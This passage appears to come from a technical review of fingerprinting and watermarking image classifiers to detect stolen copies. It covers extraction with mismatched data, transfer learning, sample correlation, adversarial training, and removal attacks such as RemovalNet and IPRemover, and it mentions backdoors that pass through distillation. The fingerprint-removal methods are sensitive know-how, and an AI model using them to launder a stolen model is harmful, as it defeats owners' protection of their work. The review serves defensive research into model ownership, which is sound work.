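| Watermark | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-100 queries | Traffic signs | Faces |
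|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComMark | 98% (78%) | 99% (72%) | 69% (23%) | 71% (28%) |
| MEA-Defender | 95% (51%) | 97% (36%) | 62% (18%) | 67% (17%) |
| Abstract images | 72% (65%) | 74% (43%) | 33% (17%) | 16% (11%) |
| Text added to pictures | 9% (36%) | 21% (53%) | 56% (18%) | 75% (16%) |

Changing the queries from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 raised the success rate of all seven watermarks, though by no more than two points for six of them. The copy also became less accurate in six of the seven cases. Lukas and colleagues found the same pattern with CINIC. The watermark by Zhu and colleagues also survived better when the attacker used CIFAR-100.

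CIFAR-100 doesn't contain the CIFAR-10 pictures and is no larger, so these results avoid two of the problems with the CINIC comparison. But the increases are small, and an owner can train a model so that its watermark passes to copies more easily than a fingerprint would. The copies were also too inaccurate to have met the limits that Lukas and colleagues used. The ComMark source was 88% accurate, ten points better than its best copy.

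The results for traffic signs and faces are harder to interpret. The watermark that adds text to pictures worked on 9% of its inputs when the attacker used CIFAR-10 and on 75% when the attacker used faces. The copy trained on faces probably didn't inherit the watermark better, because it was only 16% accurate at a ten-class task. All the watermark inputs have the same planted answer, so a broken model that gave this answer to nearly every picture would also have a high success rate.

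A fingerprint is less vulnerable to this problem if its recorded answers are spread over many classes. If ten recorded answers were equally common, a model that always answered "ship" would match on only 10% of the pictures. The high success rates in these broken copies therefore aren't evidence that fingerprints survive extraction with completely unrelated pictures.

When the source returned only hard labels instead of probabilities, copies trained on CIFAR-100 queries inherited less of the watermarks. ComMark's success rate fell from 99% to 94%, and that of the watermark made from abstract images fell from 74% to 40%. The probabilities evidently contain part of the mark when the queries come from outside the owner's classes. Yang and colleagues found that hard labels also made the ComMark copy less useful to the attacker, lowering its accuracy from 72% to 54%.

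The choice of data made a larger difference in experiments on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give an answer chosen by whoever planted them. Backdoors work the same way as trigger watermarks. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, planted ten kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers and distilled each classifier in four ways. When they used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, none of the backdoors passed to the surrogate. The other three methods used synthetic or unrelated pictures, and between three and eight of the ten backdoors passed on with success rates above 90%, depending on the method.

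Two of those methods generate pictures on which the source and the surrogate disagree, and Hong and colleagues explain why this could rediscover a trigger. Let $T$ be the source, $S$ the surrogate, $\delta$ the trigger and $D$ a measure of disagreement. At first, the surrogate doesn't respond to the trigger, so $S(x+\delta) = S(x)$. If the surrogate already agrees fairly well with the source on a clean picture $x$, then

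$$D\big(T(x+\delta),\, S(x+\delta)\big) = D\big(T(x+\delta),\, S(x)\big) \;\geq\; D\big(T(x),\, S(x)\big).$$

Adding the trigger increases the disagreement between the surrogate and the source, so a search for disagreement can produce something like the trigger. The surrogate is then trained to give the source's answer to that input. The same reasoning suggests, though only as a prediction, that data-free extraction could preserve a fingerprint particularly well, because the generator would search for mistakes that the surrogate hasn't yet copied.

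The third method used patches from a single photograph, without a generator to find disagreements. Some backdoors still transferred, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the source's soft labels. An attacker can therefore copy the backdoor behaviour without using any trigger images, through the probabilities that the source assigns to unrelated images.

A backdoored model is designed to behave normally on clean pictures, whereas a source model's outputs on ordinary pictures reflect some of the natural weaknesses that a fingerprint relies on. Using data less like the owner's should therefore matter less for a fingerprint than it did for these backdoors. The four methods also differ in ways other than the pictures they use, such as how long they train the surrogate.

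Stanton and colleagues found, using random noise and pictures of house numbers, that unrelated images don't always bring a surrogate closer to its source. Marks appear to survive well when the attacker's data differs moderately from the source model's training data. When the difference is extreme, the results vary greatly with the kind of mark and the extraction method.

### What different data costs the attacker

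An attacker with the wrong pictures may fail to build a useful copy at all. Truong and colleagues measured this cost for their CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers, which were 95.5% and 96.2% accurate. They allowed at most 50,000 distinct pictures per attack and reported the best accuracy over several training settings:

| Attacker's queries | Copy of the CIFAR-10 source | Copy of the SVHN source |
|---|---|---|
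| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| SVHN house numbers | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random inputs | 10.0% | 84.1% |

When the attacker switched to CIFAR-100 to copy the CIFAR-10 source, the copy scored only about two points lower. Truong and colleagues attribute this to both datasets coming from a collection called Tiny Images. In experiments by Lukas and colleagues, using CINIC also lowered the copy's score by about two points, but there the classes were the same and most of the pictures had a different origin. Sharing either classes or an origin seems to be enough for a useful copy.

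House numbers reduced the copy's accuracy by 29 points. Truong and colleagues also blended each CIFAR-10 picture with one from another dataset, using

$$x_{\text{in}} = (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{CIFAR}} + \lambda\,x_{\text{other}},$$

and accuracy fell as the other picture's share $\lambda$ increased. At the far end of this scale, the owner of a CIFAR-10 classifier hardly needs a fingerprint, because nobody would buy the copy.

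The SVHN classifier was again much easier to copy. A surrogate trained on the source's outputs for CIFAR-10 pictures, which contain almost no house numbers, was only 0.2 points less accurate than the source. Even random inputs produced a copy with 84.1% accuracy. Truong and colleagues suggest that recognising digits is a simpler task, which a network can learn from almost any inputs. The owner of such a model has to expect that attackers with very different kinds of data can make useful copies, and the fingerprint tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 don't cover that range of data.

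Truong and colleagues thought that collecting good pictures for a difficult task might cost the attacker nearly as much as training a model from scratch. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues were more optimistic about the attacker's prospects. They trained 180 surrogates for each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, combining three network designs, three sources of pictures (CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and an image generator), five query budgets of at most 45,000 queries and four ways of selecting queries.

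They report that attacks work better when the attacker's data is more complex than the owner's, and generally worse when it is simpler. They also found that related data makes attacks highly effective, even when it is noticeably more complex than the owner's data. CINIC's size doesn't explain this result, since the largest query budget was the same for all three sources. An owner therefore can't rely on a loss of accuracy to deter an attacker who has CINIC-like images, and the fingerprint has to survive in a copy that is good enough to sell.

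An attacker with no pictures can now generate ones close to the owner's domain. Oliynyk and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, by imitating pictures of the same kinds of object. They say their attack performs about as well as earlier data-free attacks with about a hundredth of the queries. They judged the copies by accuracy and fidelity, neither of which shows whether a fingerprint would survive.

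An attacker using different data also has trouble judging the result. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attackers with simpler data tend to overestimate how well their attack worked, while those with more complex data tend to underestimate it. An attacker trying to remove a fingerprint also does not know which pictures it contains. The attacker might stop while the copy still matches above the threshold, or keep going after the fingerprint is gone and damage the copy.

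Among the datasets tested so far, those closest to the owner's seem to offer the best chance of removal. They produce the most accurate surrogates, and the source makes relatively few mistakes on them. They also allow the attacker to use correct labels, which don't exist for unrelated images, such as a picture of a kettle given to a classifier of birds. An attacker without correct labels could try discarding the source's low-confidence answers, since those are more likely to be wrong. This would approximate the filtering that Zhu and colleagues used to weaken watermarks, but it would leave the attacker with less training data.

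## Transfer learning as a way to remove a fingerprint

Transfer learning sometimes removes a fingerprint made of conferrable examples, whereas training a new network from random weights on the source model's outputs does not, even when the attacker has the same kind of images as the owner. Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task to train a model for another, and the term is used for two quite different attacks.

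A rival can use transfer learning in two ways. In extraction with a pre-trained start, the rival downloads a network that somebody else trained on a large public collection and trains it further on answers from the company's classifier, which requires only query access. In repurposing, the rival obtains the classifier itself and adapts it to a new task, such as telling roses from tulips. This requires the company's weights, and the new model keeps many of them.

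### A pre-trained start

In the final version of their paper, Lukas and colleagues took a model pre-trained on ImageNet32 and trained it further on CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10 images labelled by their CIFAR-10 source model. The source model was 89.3% accurate.

| Attacker's pictures | Starting weights | Copy's accuracy | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 89.22% | Survived |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 model | 89.59% | Removed |
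| CINIC-10 | Random | 87.06% | Survived |
| CINIC-10 | ImageNet32 model | 88.15% | Survived |

The copy without the fingerprint was slightly more accurate than the source, so removing the fingerprint did not reduce accuracy. The attacker also didn't need to know anything about fingerprinting. Starting from a public network is a common way to train an image classifier, and a rival might do it just to save time. The attacker did need pictures like the owner's, since the fingerprint survived when the attacker used CINIC, which is consistent with the general effect of data mismatch.

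Lukas and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 gave this result because the pre-trained model may have had too few updates for the fingerprint to reach the copy. The model passed 80% accuracy after a single epoch (one pass through the training pictures). A network with random weights has to learn everything about the task from the source's answers, but a pre-trained network can already recognise shapes and textures, so it may need only small adjustments to give the right classes. In surrogates trained from random weights, the match rate rose along with accuracy, but a pre-trained model gets much of its accuracy from its earlier training.

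They did not test this conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. Training may have continued after the copy quickly reached 80%. If the attacker trained for the usual number of epochs, the copy received the usual number of updates, although they may have been smaller because its answers already agreed with most of the labels. The CINIC result is also hard to reconcile with the conjecture. Most CINIC pictures come from ImageNet, as do those in ImageNet32, so the pre-trained model should have adapted to them quickly too. The difference could instead arise because CINIC probably supplies a larger share of source-specific labels.

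One experiment could separate these explanations. The attacker would start from the ImageNet32 model, train on the source's answers to CIFAR-10 pictures for 200 epochs, and measure accuracy and match rate after each epoch. If the copy had received too few updates, its match rate should keep climbing after its accuracy levels off. If the match rate stayed low, the features learned in pre-training would be the more likely reason, because they may have weaknesses of their own that a few hundred wrong labels can't change. The experiment would also need a reference model that starts from the same ImageNet32 model but trains on correct labels, to show how often such a network matches without copying. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and CINIC pictures would show whether the pictures themselves matter.

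The owner's starting point may matter as well, because many owners build on public networks and the attacker may happen to choose the same one. In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) extracted four CIFAR-10 classifiers built on public networks, using CIFAR-100 pictures as queries and receiving only hard labels. With 10,000 or more queries, copies that began from the same public network as their source had higher accuracy and fidelity than copies trained from scratch. They didn't measure a match rate, but the higher fidelity suggests that a shared start would make a fingerprint harder to remove, so an attacker would do better to start from a different network.

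An owner could prepare for this attack by starting some of the practice surrogates from pre-trained models. But if those surrogates inherit very few of the source model's mistakes, hardly any pictures would pass the filter.

### Why recorded answers fail after repurposing

An image model usually has a large backbone, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a small head, which turns the features into an answer. To repurpose the company's classifier, the rival replaces the head with one for the new classes and trains on pictures of roses and tulips. The rival can freeze the backbone and train only the head, or fine-tune some or all of the backbone too.

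Suppose one of the company's fingerprint pictures is an altered image of a truck with the recorded answer "ship". The rival's flower service can only output "rose" or "tulip", so its match rate is zero, even if its model still contains every weight of the company's backbone. A flower classifier built without the company's model would also have a match rate of zero. Comparing positions in the output list instead of labels wouldn't help, because the new head gives each position a new meaning.

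If some of the old classes remain, the owner can still check those. *IrisFP* (2026), a fingerprinting method based on adversarial examples, proposes this and predicts that verification will get worse as the overlap between old and new classes shrinks. If three of ten classes remain and the recorded answers are spread evenly across the original ten, the owner could use only about 30 of its 100 pictures. If all the classes remain, recorded answers can work well. Guan and colleagues adapted a CIFAR-10 classifier to CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted pictures from the same classes. Both conferrable examples and IPGuard separated the copies from independent models with an AUC of 1.00.

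### Comparing pairs of answers

Guan and colleagues designed sample correlation (SAC) partly to handle changed classes. It relies on the idea that two pictures with similar outputs in the source model will probably have similar outputs in a copy, even if those outputs now mean something different. For example, a flower classifier built on the company's backbone may label two odd-looking trucks "tulip", but it should tend to give both the same label.

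For each pair of pictures $i$ and $j$, the owner measures how similar the model's outputs $o_i$ and $o_j$ are. Guan and colleagues mainly use cosine similarity,

$$C_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot o_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert\,\lVert o_j\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two lists of probabilities have the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. With $n$ pictures, this gives an $n$-by-$n$ table for the source and another for the suspect, however many classes each has. The distance between the models is the average difference between corresponding entries,

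$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|C^{\text{suspect}}_{ij} - C^{\text{source}}_{ij}\right|,$$

and the owner declares the suspect a copy if the distance is below a threshold.

For an invented example with three pictures, suppose the company's classifier gives these probabilities for truck, automobile and ship:

- picture A: 0.8, 0.2, 0
- picture B: 0.6, 0.4, 0
- picture C: 0, 0.2, 0.8

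The rival's repurposed model gives probabilities for rose and tulip of 0.9 and 0.1 for A, 0.8 and 0.2 for B, and 0.1 and 0.9 for C. An honest flower classifier gives 0.9 and 0.1 for A, 0.1 and 0.9 for B, and 0.8 and 0.2 for C. The similarities are:

| Pair | Company's model | Repurposed copy | Honest flower model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| A and C | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
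| B and C | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each pair appears twice in the full table, and each picture's similarity to itself is 1. The copy's distance is therefore 2 × (0.05 + 0.16 + 0.21) / 9, or about 0.09, while the honest model's is about 0.42. Neither flower model gave an answer that the company could have recorded in advance.

Ordinary pictures don't always work well for this, because most models for the same task group them the same way. One version of the method, SAC-w, uses training pictures that both the source and a few practice surrogates misclassify. Another, SAC-m, creates hard-to-classify pictures by pasting patches from some pictures into others and flipping the results. It needs no practice surrogates, and preparing it for CIFAR-10 took 4.45 seconds. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) extends the method to models that verify faces or recognise emotions,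 and uses JPEG-compressed pictures as inputs.

### Tests of sample correlation

Guan and colleagues repurposed a CIFAR-10 classifier for ten of the CIFAR-100 classes, and a classifier of 100 Tiny-ImageNet classes for 100 other Tiny-ImageNet classes. For each, they tried training only the last layer and training the whole network. Both versions of SAC had an AUC of 1.00 in all four tests.

These experiments used only VGG networks and generally five models of each kind, so each AUC is based on about 25 pairs of a copy and an independent model. If the two groups did not differ, the chance of all five copies being closer to the source than all five independent models would be only 1 in 252. However, five independent models are too few to estimate the rate of false accusations.

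Among the CIFAR-100 copies, training the whole network gave 77.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for independent models, so a rival would gain by repurposing the source. Training only the last layer gave 34.0%, too low for an owner to need protection from that kind of theft. Repurposed models were also easier to detect than surrogates made by extraction. Ordinary pictures gave an AUC of 1.00 on the repurposed CIFAR-10 models but only 0.88 on surrogates made from hard labels.

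Those results are for a suspect service that returns probabilities. When Guan and colleagues gave SAC only the top class, the AUC for repurposed CIFAR-10 models was 0.9 if the attacker had trained only the last layer and 0.0 if the attacker had trained every layer. An AUC of 0.0 means that every copy was further from the source than every independent model.

Guan and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger changes in the fully trained copies' features. Those changes might make the signal disappear, but they don't explain why the order would reverse. The reversal may come from how the method handles hard labels. It turns each label into a fixed list of probabilities, so two pictures have a similarity of 1 if they get the same label and a fixed lower value otherwise. A model that puts most of the unfamiliar pictures into two or three classes will have far more pairs with a similarity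 of 1 than the source. If the fully trained copies did this more than the independent models, they would look less like the source.

*FIT-Print* later tested SAC and got a very different result. It used four source models that classified either flowers or dog breeds, and made three repurposed models from each. SAC detected none of the 12, yet it flagged unrelated models as copies in 39.6% of 144 comparisons. A badly placed threshold can't explain both errors. If one threshold applied throughout, the unrelated model was closer to the source in 39.6% of comparisons than any repurposed copy was to its own source, and the AUC can't have been above about 0.60.

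The two tests used different comparison groups. Guan and colleagues compared repurposed copies with independent models for the same new task. In *FIT-Print*, the unrelated models came from the other three sources, and about a quarter of them did the same task as the source. An independent flower classifier groups pictures much as another flower classifier does, so it may resemble that classifier more than a repurposed copy would. This can't explain all of the 39.6%, but it suggests that a judge should compare a suspect with independent models for the suspect's task.

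*FIT-Print* also found methods that detected all 12 repurposed models. One of them, the paper's own FIT-ModelDiff, compares a model's output for an altered picture with its output for the original. A cosine similarity above about 0.92 counts as a 1, and anything else as a −1. The owner adjusts 256 pictures until the results match a chosen pattern, such as a small logo. The number of classes doesn't matter, because each comparison uses two outputs from the same model. The owner declares a suspect a copy if fewer than 31.6% of its 256 values differ from the pattern. At most 22.7% differed for any copy, and no unrelated model fell below the threshold.

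However, the owner had used practice copies to adjust the pictures, and the test again assumed access to probabilities. *FIT-Print* leaves repurposed models out of its hard-label experiments and says that detecting them from top classes alone is an open problem.

### Tracing a model to its pre-trained layers

Chen and colleagues offer a partial answer to that problem, using only top classes to find out which pre-trained network a model was built on. They call the pre-trained network the teacher and the new model the student, although this student contains layers copied from the teacher and doesn't learn from the teacher's answers.

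For each candidate network, they take an ordinary photograph $x$ and construct a second picture $x'$ that produces nearly the same features in the candidate's backbone $B$:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \lVert B(\tilde{x}) - B(x)\rVert_2.$$

The search starts from a plain grey picture and takes 30,000 steps. The result often looks like patterned noise to a person, but the candidate's backbone produces almost the same features for it as for the photograph. If the suspect uses that backbone, its head should therefore give the same answer for both pictures, whatever task it was trained for. A different backbone will usually produce different features for the two pictures. The candidate with the largest share of matching answers is the likely origin, but if that share is too low, the method names no candidate.

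Chen and colleagues built 126 models on seven public networks, for tasks that included recognising digits, animals and facial features. When they froze the backbones, they identified the right network for all 126 models, using either 100 or 50 pairs per candidate. Identification accuracy generally fell when they fine-tuned more of the backbone. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages from the training data, were especially sensitive to fine-tuning, perhaps because training on new pictures changes those averages.

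The method was less reliable on models that it should not have matched to any candidate. It wrongly named a candidate for 5 of 18 models built on a network outside the seven, and for 5 of 36 models trained from scratch. False matches arise because a classifier may put all unfamiliar pictures in one class. For example, a digit classifier built on one network gave matching answers to 86% of the pairs made for another.

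To guard against this, Chen and colleagues discard all matches on the most common answer and require at least seven matches on other answers. Seven is $\log_2(1/0.01)$ rounded up, for a 1% risk of being misled by a model that assigns classes at random. With 100 pairs made from ordinary photographs, all 126 correct attributions passed this test.

An attacker who expects the test can defeat it with little or no loss of accuracy. In a trial with 21 models, Chen and colleagues retrained the whole network on the new task while pushing its internal features away from the original's. Correct attributions fell from 21 to 7, where guessing among seven candidates would give about 3. Average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 77.5% without this countermeasure. Cropping and resizing each input image instead reduced correct attributions to 13 but lowered accuracy to 72.3%.

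The method also has trouble with closely related networks. When some candidates were fine-tuned versions of others, it traced only 34 of 54 models correctly. This would be a serious weakness for a company that built its classifier on a public network. A rival could claim to have started from the same network, and a match would be little evidence against that claim.

### New kinds of output, and distillation

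The newest of these tests, in *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), changes the form of the models' answers by repurposing them between classification, object detection (drawing boxes around objects) and segmentation (assigning every pixel to a class). *UniReFP* alters pictures in groups of ten so that the protected model finds the same five kinds of object in every picture of a group, while independent models find different kinds. The owner checks only whether a suspect model's lists of objects agree within each group, ignoring the boxes and outlines.

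Each test compared 50 repurposed models with 50 independent ones, for one change of task on one of three datasets. The AUC was above 0.8 in all 18 tests and at least 0.97 in 13 of them. Removing part of the backbone before repurposing lowered the AUC to as little as 0.74. Repurposing never changed the kinds of object involved, so these results don't extend to cases such as a vehicle classifier repurposed to recognise flowers.

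Geng and colleagues tested the same fingerprints against distillation, with no change of task. For the three classifiers, the AUC was close to chance after distillation (0.45, 0.56 and 0.48) but at least 0.99 after fine-tuning or pruning. For the detection and segmentation models, the AUC after distillation ranged from 0.26 to nearly 1.00. A repurposed model, like a fine-tuned or pruned one, keeps most of the original backbone, so a fingerprint's survival in it is weak evidence that the fingerprint would survive extraction.

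A rival could also extract the company's classifier and then repurpose the copy for flowers. The final model would have neither the company's weights nor its classes. *FIT-Print*, Guan and colleagues, and Geng and colleagues all tested extraction and repurposing separately, so their results don't show whether any signal would survive the combination.

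## Adversarial training and the fingerprints designed since

Transfer learning removed a fingerprint only when the attacker had pictures like the owner's, and perhaps only by accident. Adversarial training is a more direct attack. It teaches a model to give the same answer after small changes to a picture, and fingerprints made of adversarial examples rely on such changes. Yang and colleagues single it out as a threat to these fingerprints.

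### What the copy learns

For each picture, the attacker looks for the small alteration that increases the surrogate's error most, and trains the surrogate to give the source model's original answer anyway:

$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} H\big(F(x),\,S(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $F(x)$ is the source's answer to the unaltered picture, $H$ is the cross-entropy, and no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

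Suppose the company's fingerprint includes an altered picture of a truck that its classifier labels a ship. The rival has never seen this picture, but it may have sent the company's service the original, or a similar picture, and received the correct label, "truck". Adversarial training then teaches the surrogate to give that label to every picture close to the one the rival sent, including those the company's classifier would label a ship, so the surrogate avoids copying the classifier's weaknesses.

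A linear classifier makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose it computes a score $z = w \cdot x + b$ and answers "truck" if the score is positive. Changing each pixel value by up to $\epsilon$ can lower the score by as much as

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and each value can change by up to $\epsilon = 0.025$, the score can fall by 3.84. An alteration too small to notice can then make the classifier mislabel a truck that had a score of 3. If another classifier gives the same truck a score of 3 using weights with an average size of 0.02, its score can fall by only 1.54, so its answer stays "truck". Ordinary training does little to favour the second classifier, but adversarial training favours it by measuring the error after the worst alteration.

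Adversarial training does, however, copy the source's mistakes on unaltered pictures. If the source calls a photograph of a cat a dog, the surrogate learns to answer "dog" for that photograph and everything near it. But Lukas and colleagues build their fingerprint from pictures that the source classifies correctly, so the attacker mostly has the right answers near the fingerprint. An attacker with mismatched pictures would collect more wrong answers and might copy more of the fingerprint despite the adversarial training. This prediction follows from the label explanation and would need its own experiment.

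### From 100% to 15%

In the final version of their paper, Lukas and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 surrogate adversarially from random weights. It matched on only 15% of a fingerprint with an alteration limit of 0.025, far below the 75% threshold. Its accuracy was 89.75%, slightly higher than the source's 89.30%.

The surrogate matched less often than a typical reference model, and only slightly more often than random guessing would. But the owner can't treat such a low score as a sign of guilt, because an honest developer's model would probably score just as low if it had been adversarially trained, perhaps to protect a safety system from tampering.

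The early version of the paper listed adversarial training among the attacks that the fingerprint withstood. In that test, the attacker briefly fine-tuned the source model on adversarial examples, and the match rate stayed at 100%. The two tests differ mainly in where the training started. The fine-tuned model began with all of the source's weights, and therefore its decision boundaries, and the brief training didn't move those boundaries far enough to change its answers. The surrogate in the later test started without the source's weaknesses, and adversarial training kept it from acquiring them.

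Ordinary fine-tuning hardly affected the fingerprint on either CINIC or ImageNet32. When Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of their ImageNet32 source model, its accuracy rose from 55.7% to 61.3%, but it still matched on 100% of the fingerprint. The match rate fell only when they replaced the last layer with random weights before training the whole network. That lowered the match rate to 82% and the accuracy to 45.0%.

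The size of the alterations may also have mattered. The early version compared methods of making fingerprint images at a limit of 0.15, six times the later limit. A model that is robust to small changes can still be vulnerable to larger ones. But the two limits may not be on the same scale, because the early experiments rescaled the pixel values first.

An owner could try to counter adversarial training with larger alterations, but these also fool more reference models, which leaves little room for a threshold between copies and independent models. The owner could instead include adversarially trained surrogates among the practice models. The search would then favour pictures that copies still misclassify after adversarial training, if it could find any that independent models classify differently.

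### Noise and voting

For the early version, Lukas and colleagues had also designed two attacks specifically against their fingerprint. Adding noise to the source's answers removed the fingerprint only with a loss of nine percentage points of accuracy, and averaging the answers of three surrogates didn't remove it at all.

Averaging cancels mistakes that a single surrogate makes by chance, but the three surrogates tend to share the mistakes they learn from the source. Noise weakens those shared mistakes and the useful answers alike. Adversarial training leaves the source's answers to ordinary pictures intact and changes only what the surrogate learns about slightly altered versions of those pictures. This probably explains why it removed so much more of the fingerprint without reducing accuracy.

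Adversarial training doesn't always preserve a stolen model's accuracy. In a different setting, researchers found that it lowered accuracy by about 6 to 13 percentage points. The loss depends on how strong the alterations are and how many unaltered pictures the attacker mixes in, so the settings used for the 2021 surrogate may have been unusually favourable. Accuracy on altered pictures could benefit some buyers but be irrelevant to others.

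### An attack that starts from stolen weights

*REMOVALNET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack by someone who already has the source model's weights but doesn't know which fingerprint the owner uses. The attacker trains the stolen model to produce internal features and probabilities that differ from the source model's, while keeping the same top class on ordinary pictures.

Yao and colleagues attacked *IPGuard*, among other fingerprints. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with RemovalNet when the attacker has a small part of the owner's training data. Independent models are those that Yao and colleagues trained without the source model's weights.

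| Task | Accuracy of source | Accuracy after RemovalNet | IPGuard match after fine-tuning | After RemovalNet | Independent models | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 87.2% | 88.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| Traffic signs | 92.3% | 91.9% | 85.7% | 25.1% | 24.2% | 47.2% |
| Skin lesions | 98.8% | 97.3% | 90.2% | 16.4% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| Gender from faces | 97.7% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 29.9% | 3.9% | 41.0% |
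| ImageNet | 71.1% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

RemovalNet lowered every average match rate below the threshold, and the copies lost less than four percentage points of accuracy. But on two of the tasks, some of the signal remained. The copied gender classifiers matched on 29.9% of the fingerprint, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, while independent models matched on 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The attack succeeded on this task partly because the threshold was 41%. A threshold of 15% would have identified most of the copies without flagging typical independent models.

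Yao and colleagues also tested three other methods for comparing models and report that RemovalNet evaded them all, but one of their results for ZEST doesn't fit this. ZEST approximates each model with simpler ones and measures how far apart those are. For a classifier that detects smiles, RemovalNet copies made with other people's pictures had an average ZEST distance of 21.6. The threshold for an independent model was 23.9, so the typical copy was still too close to its source to pass as one.

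The attack worked with only 2% of the available substitute images, which came to 750 images of skin lesions or 400 images of faces. It also takes about 1,000 training steps, whereas Knockoff Nets needed 6,000 to 8,000 to reach a similar accuracy on CIFAR-10.

In these tests, the owner was no safer when the attacker used data from outside the owner's training set. For CIFAR-10, the match rate was 6.1% when the attacker used pictures from the owner's training set and 0.2% when the pictures came from CINIC-10. Using pictures from other collections lowered the match rate for gender from 29.9% to 24.7% and hardly changed it for skin lesions. But Lukas and colleagues had found that CINIC pictures made a fingerprint harder to remove.

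The two results are compatible. An extraction attacker uses the pictures to learn the source's behaviour, but a RemovalNet attacker already has that behaviour in the stolen weights and uses the pictures to push the copy away from it. Pictures can do this well without exactly resembling the owner's. IPGuard is also an easier target than conferrable examples, which Yao and colleagues didn't attack.

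In their distillation baseline on CIFAR-10, copies matched on 88.5% of the IPGuard fingerprint, but they reused the source's weights and learned from its internal features. IPGuard had failed when Lukas and colleagues retrained copies from random weights. A fingerprint that survives one study's distillation may therefore fail completely against another's.

The changes might give the thief away in another way, so Yao and colleagues checked whether RemovalNet had made the CIFAR-10 copy unusually easy to fool. Under one standard adversarial attack, the copy classified 42.2% of altered pictures correctly, compared with 50.1% for the source and 41.9% for independent models. The copy was about as easy to fool as an independent model, so an owner couldn't identify it this way.

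### Reconstructing the owner's pictures

If mismatched pictures preserve a fingerprint, an attacker might try to get pictures closer to the owner's. *IPRemover* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs them from the stolen model. It generates pictures that the stolen model classifies as typical members of each class and whose internal statistics resemble those of the original training data. The attacker trains a new model on these pictures, then improves it with a weakened form of distillation that mixes the stolen model's outputs with the new model's own.

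A thief needs the source's weights to do this. The rival in the example can only send queries, so it could generate pictures in other ways but couldn't use the statistics stored in the company's model.

Zong and colleagues closely studied a fingerprint called MetaFinger. The model's owner trains noisy inputs to produce particular answers from the protected model and its copies but not from other models. In their study, the protected model was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90.92% accuracy, and the fingerprint had 100 inputs. They set the match-rate threshold for identifying copies at 62%, the highest rate among networks trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 without using the protected model.

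| Attacker's pictures | Form of distillation | Copy's accuracy | Match rate | Copies detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 85.3% | 85.3% | 3 of 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 89.4% | 98.7% | 3 of 3 |
| Reconstructed | Weakened | 83.0% | 44.3% | 0 of 3 |
| Reconstructed, with 1% of the owner's data | Weakened | 84.6% | 39.7% | 0 of 3 |
| Reconstructed, with 5% of the owner's data | Weakened | 87.4% | 33.0% | 0 of 3 |

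The first two rows are good evidence that a fingerprint can survive extraction with pictures from other classes. The CIFAR-100 copy was almost as accurate as the source and matched it on nearly the whole fingerprint. The traffic-sign copy was less accurate and had a lower match rate, consistent with the mixed results of watermark experiments that used very different data. But without a copy distilled on CIFAR-10 itself, we can't tell whether the mismatched data raised the match rate.

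In the other rows, the attacker changed both the pictures and the training method, and the new method deliberately reduces the source's influence. Either change could account for the drop from 98.7% to 44.3%, so these rows alone don't show that reconstruction undoes the protection that mismatch gave. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could distil one copy with the ordinary method on reconstructed pictures and another with the new method on CIFAR-100.

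The method may matter more, since several of the backdoors planted by Hong and colleagues passed to copies through synthetic pictures. But pictures designed to be typical of their class should contain few of the ambiguous cases in which a source model's answers are most distinctive.

Adding correctly labelled pictures from the owner's training data lowered the match rate further, from 44.3% to 33.0%, and raised accuracy by more than four points. Correct labels had also lowered the match rate for Lukas and colleagues.

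Whether these attacks count as removal depends on how much accuracy the copy may lose. Lukas and colleagues set the limit at 3.75 points for CIFAR-10. The copy made entirely from reconstructed pictures lost 7.9 points and would have failed. The copy made with 5% of the owner's labelled data, or about 2,500 pictures, lost 3.5 points and would just have passed. Many more attackers could find 2,500 correctly labelled pictures than 50,000.

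Zong and colleagues also ran the version without outside data against IPGuard. On CIFAR-10, neither the copies nor the independent models used to set the threshold matched any of the fingerprint, so there was nothing to evade. On traffic signs, the copies matched on 6% of the fingerprint and the independent models on at most 3%. They argue that such a low threshold would be unreliable in practice, which is fair, particularly because they had only two independent models to set it with.

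Zong and colleagues also suggest that an owner couldn't claim a model trained only on the reconstructed pictures, because it would have learned from "legal" data. That depends on what the owner has to prove. Everything the model learned would still come from the source, so the field would class it as a surrogate, even if no existing test could identify it. The attacker would also have a less accurate model to sell, since accuracy fell as Zong and colleagues relied less on the source's answers.

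### Looking for traces of training data

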